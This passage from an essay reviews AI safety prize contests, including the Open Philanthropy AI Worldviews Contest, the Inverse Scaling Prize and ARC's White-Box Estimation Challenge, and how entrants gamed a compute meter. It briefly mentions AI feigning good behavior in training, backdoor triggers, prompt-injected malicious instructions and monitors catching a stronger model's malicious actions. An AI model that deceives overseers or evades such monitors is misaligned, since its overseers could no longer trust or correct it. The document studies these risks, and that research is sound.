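Ten days after the bankruptcy, Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving) promised its own contest so that this effort would not be wasted. *Pre-Announcing the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Jason Schukraft, 2022) said that the prizes would be smaller and the rules different. Schukraft later confirmed that the contest would accept anything first published since September 23, 2022, the day the Future Fund announced its prize.

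*Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft and Favaloro, 2023) set a deadline of May 31 and offered $225,000 in prizes, less than half of a single $500,000 Future Fund award. The contest kept the Future Fund's questions about AGI arriving by 2043 and about catastrophe if AGI arrives by 2070, but dropped the one about 2100. Entrants could sell shares in their possible winnings to investors through the website Manifund.

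The new rules addressed several complaints about the old ones. Open Philanthropy guaranteed all six prizes and did not require an essay to shift beliefs by any particular amount. After a blind screening to remove entries not made in good faith, judges would consider all the others, choose at least 24 finalists and pick the winners. Two-thirds of the score depended on how far an essay changed a judge's beliefs, and one-third on how well it clarified the concepts. An essay could also win by changing how a judge spread probability over dates, even if the central estimate stayed the same.

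The judges were Open Philanthropy employees, who remained anonymous so that entrants would not write for one person. Their estimates for AGI by 2043 ranged from about 10% to about 45%, the same figures as the Future Fund's two thresholds. An entrant who persuaded Beckstead to adopt the highest or lowest of these estimates would have won $500,000. The judges' estimates of catastrophe ranged even more widely, from about 5% to about 50%. So much disagreement within one funder makes it hard to define what changing the funder's mind would mean.

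Open Philanthropy dropped the outside panel. Thorstad objected again, arguing that like-minded groups tend to reinforce their own views, and that a foundation offering a scientific prize would normally put only one or two of its own members on the jury. Schukraft shared the worry about groupthink and admitted that the judges might miss an excellent point from someone who argued very differently, but said an outsider would find it harder to represent Open Philanthropy's point of view. He also mentioned a separate project in which staff worked directly with people who disagreed with them about AI risk.

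Another commenter, Larks, defended the arrangement by arguing that if Open Philanthropy added a social conservative to the jury, an entrant could win with arguments that appealed to her but that the funder found useless. Thorstad answered by distinguishing arguments Open Philanthropy finds compelling from arguments that are compelling. Larks is right that only the staff can report what changed their minds. But their votes cannot reveal a blind spot they all share, which is the kind of error a funder most needs outsiders to find. ARC also judged its own contest, but it published counterexamples that entrants could examine and dispute, whereas a judge who simply remains unpersuaded does not have to produce anything comparable.

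### The winners

The contest received 135 entries. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, named six winning essays:

| Prize | Winner | Thesis |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow | Financial markets do not expect transformative AI in the next 30 years |
| $50,000 | Quintin Pope | Human evolution gives no reason to expect a "sharp left turn," a sudden jump in AI abilities that defeats efforts at alignment |
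| $37,500 | David Wheaton | By default, there is less than a 1% chance that AI will feign good behavior in training to pursue other goals later |
| $37,500 | Zach Freitas-Groff | Classes of comparable events can provide a starting estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe or takeover |
| $25,000 | Michael Cohen | AI that learns by imitation probably poses no existential threat |
| $25,000 | Alex Bates | Proper allowance for uncertainty at each step toward an AI disaster lowers the estimated risk |

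Open Philanthropy gave a separate $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and subject experts made predictions and tried to persuade one another. Schukraft called the results the best recent challenge to Open Philanthropy's views on AI. The award was larger than any prize in the contest, and Open Philanthropy had already recommended $6.3 million in grants to the institute.

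Several readers were surprised by the choices. Zvi Mowshowitz, who had helped start the AI Alignment Prize, had published a rebuttal of the essay on financial markets and regretted not entering it in the contest. Daniel Eth thought it was obvious without any analysis that markets did not expect AGI. Matthew Barnett replied that obvious theories still deserve precise tests, but he doubted one of the essay's central predictions, that interest rates would rise once investors took transformative AI seriously. If they became more eager to invest, he argued, the extra supply of money could push rates down.

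Bates's essay started a more technical argument about how to combine forecasters' answers. He used the geometric mean of the odds, which gives very low estimates more influence than an ordinary average does. Zach Stein-Perlman thought the headline figure should have been the ordinary average, 9.7%. Jaime Sevilla defended the geometric mean, which he said had the better record in forecasting, but objected that Bates had treated the answers about each step as independent. People who think one step toward disaster is likely may well think the same of the next, so Sevilla would have calculated each forecaster's total risk and then combined the totals.

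### Whether the contest changed the funder's mind

Schukraft cautioned that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning essays. They had sometimes liked a clear argument for a conclusion they rejected. He could also easily imagine another panel choosing different winners. When a reader asked how Open Philanthropy's views had changed, he said he would not interpret the essays "as collectively moving our views a ton." Another reader asked whether and how any submission had changed a judge's estimate, but no one answered in the discussion.

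This is a disappointing result for a contest that based two-thirds of the score on changing judges' beliefs. Some judges may have changed their minds on particular points, but Open Philanthropy did not say which. Mowshowitz complained that almost nobody would know what to do with the work that had gone into the contest unless they knew which arguments the judges had found useful.

Schukraft was not surprised that the winners were more skeptical of AI risk than Open Philanthropy was, because the contest was meant to attract challenges to the organization's views. But an essay arguing that AGI would come sooner, or be more dangerous, than the staff believed would also have challenged those views. An entry by Marius Hobbhahn, which one commenter recommended, gave reasons for expecting AGI earlier than one of Open Philanthropy's own reports did, but it did not win a prize.

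Later evidence makes that omission look worse. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored forecasts on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found that superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall. On AI, however, the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants underestimated progress, and that superforecasters underestimated it most. Language models scored much higher than forecasters had expected on three standard tests, including one in mathematics.

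The participants made their forecasts between June and October 2022, so a superforecaster panel judging the Future Fund's contest a few months later might well have been too receptive to arguments that AGI was far away. The same results suggest that Beckstead's 20% for AGI by 2043 was more likely too low than too high, which makes porby's unpaid essay look better. They are much less informative about Beckstead's 15% for catastrophe, or about the winning essays on risk, because a model's test scores do not show whether people will keep control of it.

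## Contests that pay for a measurable result

In the contests described so far, judges chose the winners, and others disputed whether they were qualified to do so. An organizer who can rank entries by a number avoids much of that argument. OscarD's conditions for recommending prizes include easy checking, an unpredictable winner and the chance of wide publicity. If entries are easy to check, the organizer can accept them from anyone, including people no funder would have thought of backing. In alignment, however, it is hard to find something that is both measurable and worth measuring.

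### The Inverse Scaling Prize

Language models learn by predicting text that people have written, and larger models generally predict it better. In June 2022, Ian McKenzie, Ethan Perez, Sam Bowman and six other researchers offered up to $250,000 for important tasks on which larger models do worse. They suspected that training on text teaches some bad behavior, in which case making models larger would make it worse.

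The contest advertised a top prize of $100,000, five second prizes of $20,000 each, and ten third prizes of $5,000 each. Each entrant submitted at least 300 questions with correct answers, an argument that the task was important, and a plot showing how GPT-3 models of different sizes performed.

In *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) describe two safeguards against entries that only appeared to show larger models doing worse. They ran each task on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, so that entrants could not win with questions that tripped up only the public models. They also hired people to answer a sample of the questions, because anyone could make larger models look worse by swapping the labels "true" and "false." Their answers matched at least 98% of the sampled labels in every winning task.

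Three of the winning tasks give an idea of what entrants found:

- **Redefine** tells the model to treat π as 462 and asks for its first digit. Larger models are more likely to answer 3.
- **Memo Trap** asks for a quote that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" and ends in "heavy." Larger models more often end it with "fonder."
- **Hindsight Neglect** gives examples in which every good bet wins and every bad bet loses. It then describes a bet that loses about $47 on average but happened to win $5. Larger models more often call it the right decision.

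In the comments on *Inverse Scaling Prize*, the organizers' announcement of the first-round winners, one reader saw Hindsight Neglect as an early sign of a problem much like ELK, which appears once an AI is smart enough to model the people rating it. Another replied that the small models in this experiment were just guessing, so they had no better understanding to lose.

The contest closed in October 2022 with 99 entries, according to McKenzie and colleagues. They count 50 in the first round, although the announcement at the time gave 43. They awarded eleven third prizes, one more than planned, for a total of $55,000, and no second or grand prizes. The grand prize depended on reviewers' judgment as well as measurement. A task had to show steadily worse results on every model tested, and reviewers had to find the case for its importance very convincing. The organizers said they had not found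 the kind of robust, major long-term problem that would have justified a grand prize.

The FTX Future Fund had promised the prize money, and Open Philanthropy took over the funding after FTX went bankrupt, so these winners fared better than entrants to the AI Worldview Prize. The organizers released the eleven datasets and made the winners coauthors of their paper, which traces the failures to four likely causes. One is that larger models rely more on what they memorized in training and less on the instructions in the prompt.

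Results from larger models soon complicated the finding. A reader of the first-round announcement had noticed a kink in many of the curves and suggested that the trend might reverse at still larger sizes. On several of the winning tasks, the trend reversed with Google's PaLM models, whose performance fell at first and then recovered as size increased. But GPT-4 still corrected a typo in a sentence it was supposed to copy exactly. On a task about malicious instructions hidden in a prompt, performance first improved with size and then got worse.

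McKenzie and colleagues concluded that even the direction of a trend in small models may not hold in larger ones. This warning is useful, but it weakens the idea behind the prize. The entries were easy to verify on 2022 models, but verification could not show whether the failures would last.

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behavior, also paid for examples of failure. In its 2025 misalignment bounty, it asked for reproducible cases of AI agents pursuing unintended or unsafe goals. It received 295 submissions and gave awards to nine.

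### ARC's White-Box Estimation Challenge

The Alignment Research Center launched its contest in May 2026 with AIcrowd, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions. The contest uses a multilayer perceptron, a simple neural network made of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum, or zero if the sum is negative. The organizers choose the weights at random. An entry is a program that reads the weights and predicts the average output of each neuron in the last layer when the network's inputs are drawn at random from a normal distribution.

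The obvious method is sampling, which means averaging the results of many random inputs. ARC hopes instead for mechanistic estimates, which use only the weights. This is easy in the first layer. If a neuron's weights are w₁, w₂ and so on, its weighted sum is normally distributed with standard deviation ‖w‖ = √(w₁² + w₂² + …). Setting negative values to zero then gives an average of exactly ‖w‖/√(2π), or about 0.4‖w‖. But the second layer's inputs are not normally distributed or independent of one another, so later layers require approximations, and the errors build up.

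ARC's own method carries the averages, the correlations and some finer statistics known as cumulants from layer to layer. Hilton (2026) reported in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* that the method beats sampling on wide networks without running the network. It breaks down as the number of layers grows, and ARC wanted entrants to improve on it.

ARC could not have scored ELK proposals this way because nobody had an answer key. Its staff had to look for a counterexample to each proposal instead. In *Competing with sampling*, Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues (2025) describe ARC's new focus on outperforming random sampling, which they call a more concrete goal than ARC's earlier ones. To produce an answer key for this goal, the organizers run each network on roughly 15,000 times as many inputs as an entry could, and treat the resulting averages as correct.

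This matters for safety because of rare disasters. Neyman and colleagues imagine a detector that labels each of a model's outputs as catastrophic or not. The average of these labels is then the probability of a catastrophe, which developers would try to reduce in training. If that probability is one in a billion, a million test runs will almost certainly produce no catastrophe, but a calculation from the weights might still reveal the danger.

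### Scores, prizes and AI-written entries

For each network, the grader computes the average squared error of the predictions and multiplies it by the share of the compute budget that the program used. Lower scores are better. The multiplier has a minimum, so that a very cheap but inaccurate program cannot win:

score = squared error × max(minimum, compute used ÷ compute budget)

AIcrowd's overview of the challenge gives the minimum multiplier as 0.5, so an entrant gains nothing by using less than half the budget. However, AIcrowd's *Phase 1 update* (2026) gives it as 0.1. The lower figure seems to have applied in Phase 1, since one team reported an average multiplier of 0.48.

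An entry by skye_nygaard (2026), described in *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, shows how the score works under either minimum. Its squared error was 2.416 × 10⁻⁷ and it used 64.19% of the budget, so its score was the product of the two, about 1.55 × 10⁻⁷. Like sampling, the program runs the network on many inputs, but it spaces its 66,048 inputs by an algebraic rule instead of choosing them at random. An earlier version used almost 99% of the budget. The entrant cut the score by 35% on a set of test networks just by multiplying matrices with fewer operations, which left the error practically unchanged.

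The organizers changed the network between rounds and added $50,000 to the $100,000 they had first announced.

| Round | Closing date (2026) | Neurons per layer × layers | Prizes for score | Prize for best idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | June | 256 × 8 | none | none |
| Phase 1 | August 10 | 256 × 32 | $25,000, $10,000, $5,000 | $10,000 |
| Phase 2 | October 17 | 1,024 × 16 | $50,000, $20,000, $10,000 | $20,000 |

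The contest also awards $500 to $5,000 for helpful contributions such as bug reports, which is why AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) puts the total at more than $150,000.

One of the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) reasons for holding the contest is to find out how far AI systems can get by steadily improving a score, so it encourages entrants to use language models as much as they like. Its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) ask entrants to disclose which code and text a model wrote and to label any explanation they have not checked. One entrant, skye_nygaard, disclosed that the code was "substantially model-written" and described the account of the method as a reading of code the entrant had not written line by line.

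AIcrowd first planned to announce the results on October 1, but then moved the closing date to October 17. A participant asking about payment gave November 15 as the date for naming the winners. Entrants' published scores come from the public leaderboard, which does not decide the prizes. *A technique census of Phase 1* cites an entrant who scanned 1,405 graded submissions. The number of teams must be much smaller, because each team could submit up to 50 times a day.

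### How entrants exploited the metric

To measure efficiency fairly, AIcrowd wrote a program called flopscope that counts arithmetic operations. ARC warned at the launch that the program was "definitely hackable," and by August AIcrowd was reporting that many submissions had exploited gaps in it. Flopscope counted a 64-bit operation the same as a 32-bit one, so entrants packed two numbers into one and got two results from a single counted operation. It didn't count copying data, so they computed large tables in advance and looked up the answers without adding to their totals.

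Some entrants also ran their calculations outside flopscope. AIcrowd counted that time as roughly the work one processor core could do, but the machines gave entrants several cores. AIcrowd changed how much each operation counted, limited entrants' own code to one core and regraded the affected submissions. It said that the vast majority of a random sample had not used the extra cores this way. One participant calculated that work outside flopscope still counted for only about half as much as it should. The organizers banned such work for Phase 2.

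The organizers had to let entrants pack 32 yes-or-no values into a single integer, because the meter cannot distinguish the result from an ordinary number.

Entrants could also score well by tailoring a program to the 50 public test networks. An entrant noticed a submission that used varying amounts of computation on those networks but exactly the same amount on every private one, as marius_binner reported in *Phase 1 final evaluation question*. AIcrowd does not forbid this, but it awards the prizes for performance on new networks, where memorized answers are useless.

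*A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026) reports that two entries at the top of the leaderboard had scores of 9.5 × 10⁻¹¹ and 1.5 × 10⁻⁹, far better than any published technique could explain. Both entries disappeared from the leaderboard after a final regrading, and one of their authors was left with an ordinary score of 1.34 × 10⁻⁷.

### Accurate answers without the understanding ARC wanted

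The organizers could fix most of these loopholes because they knew how computation should be counted. A more serious problem came from entrants who followed the rules. ARC had "strongly" expected the best programs to avoid sampling entirely, but AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) reports that the best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations of sampling. The organizers then made the network wider and shallower so that methods like ARC's would be more competitive.

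Two entries from Team Puffi illustrate the mismatch. According to jamesrahenry, the team's main entry used the same kind of carefully spaced inputs as skye_nygaard's and scored about 9.1 × 10⁻⁸. Its other entry used a mechanistic method. On a common set of networks, this method had about a quarter of the error of a version of ARC's own mechanistic method, a large advance on the problem ARC cares about. But its error was still about eight times that of the spaced inputs, and the entry received a worse score of 1.65 × 10⁻⁶.

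ARC had prepared for this by offering a prize for the best idea, which goes to the method that ARC's staff think most improves their understanding. They say they are less interested in programs that rely heavily on sampling or finely tuned constants. ARC offers $30,000 for the best idea and $120,000 for the best scores, so most of the money may go to work that it finds less useful.

The organizers had said from the start that they expected to change the network's dimensions, and ARC's existing results were for wide networks. Both facts weigh against seeing the change of network as unfair. ARC allowed every method because it ultimately wants whichever works best. But if sampling keeps winning, that should count as evidence against ARC's approach, at least for networks of these shapes.

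ARC is also betting that methods for random networks will carry over to trained ones. The underlying principle is that some mechanistic method can always do at least as well as sampling. When a LessWrong reader asked what the bet was based on, ARC mainly cited examples where the principle seems to hold and a lack of convincing counterexamples. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) report in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that a stronger version, in which the mechanistic method always does strictly better, is false. The counterexample, which an internal OpenAI model found in a collaboration with ARC, does not refute the original principle.

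### Can a prize measure progress on alignment?

OscarD doubts that anyone can specify a solution to alignment, or even to a narrow part of it, in enough detail for a technical prize. He is more hopeful about hardware for verifying how people use AI chips, whose requirements are easier to write down. He also sees possibilities in AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned. A contest might ask entrants to use a weak model to build a monitor that catches a stronger model's malicious actions, with a minimum success rate and a limit on computation. In interpretability, the trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel offered $50,000 for finding the hidden trigger in a backdoored model.

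His pessimism about narrow parts of alignment seems too strong if it covers failures that researchers already know how to recognize. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods against ten problems with public benchmarks, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on larger models and on a benchmark the agents had not optimized for. These methods outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. For problems like these, a funder may soon do better to pay for computing time than to offer a prize.

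Chen and colleagues name eliciting latent knowledge as an example of a task that is hard to supervise. A 2026 competition on lie detection, run by Schmidt Sciences, the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) and Cadenza Labs, comes close to this problem. An organizer can score a lie detector on statements known to be true or false. ELK is about statements that nobody can label, and on those the detector might be no better than a human simulator. A high score would therefore be encouraging but would not settle the question ARC asked in 2022.

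OscarD warned that entrants will exploit a large prize with badly chosen conditions. His alternative is a panel of expert judges, but that takes more work, and entrants can learn to write what the judges like to read. Austin replied that he had become "a bit more bearish" on essay prizes since the Future Fund era, though he still thought prizes in general were worth trying.

Austin's view that prizes are good at revealing talent suggests a partial solution. A flawed metric does less damage if the aim is to find capable people, because the organizers can look at how an entrant worked as well as at the score. AIcrowd's *Townhall Summary & Recording* (2026) says that ARC will review roughly the top ten submissions for the idea prize, and the write-ups include failed experiments that reveal a good deal about the entrants. Heavy use of AI makes entrants' ability harder to judge, since a high score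 may owe more to the model than to the person directing it.

Paying for high scores also gives entrants a reason to keep their methods secret. The entrant who scanned the 1,405 submissions found 864 with better scores than their own, and almost none had a public explanation. Some entrants did publish their methods, and others built on those methods. One entrant, pranay212, combined parts of several and achieved the lowest squared error of any documented entry up to that point.
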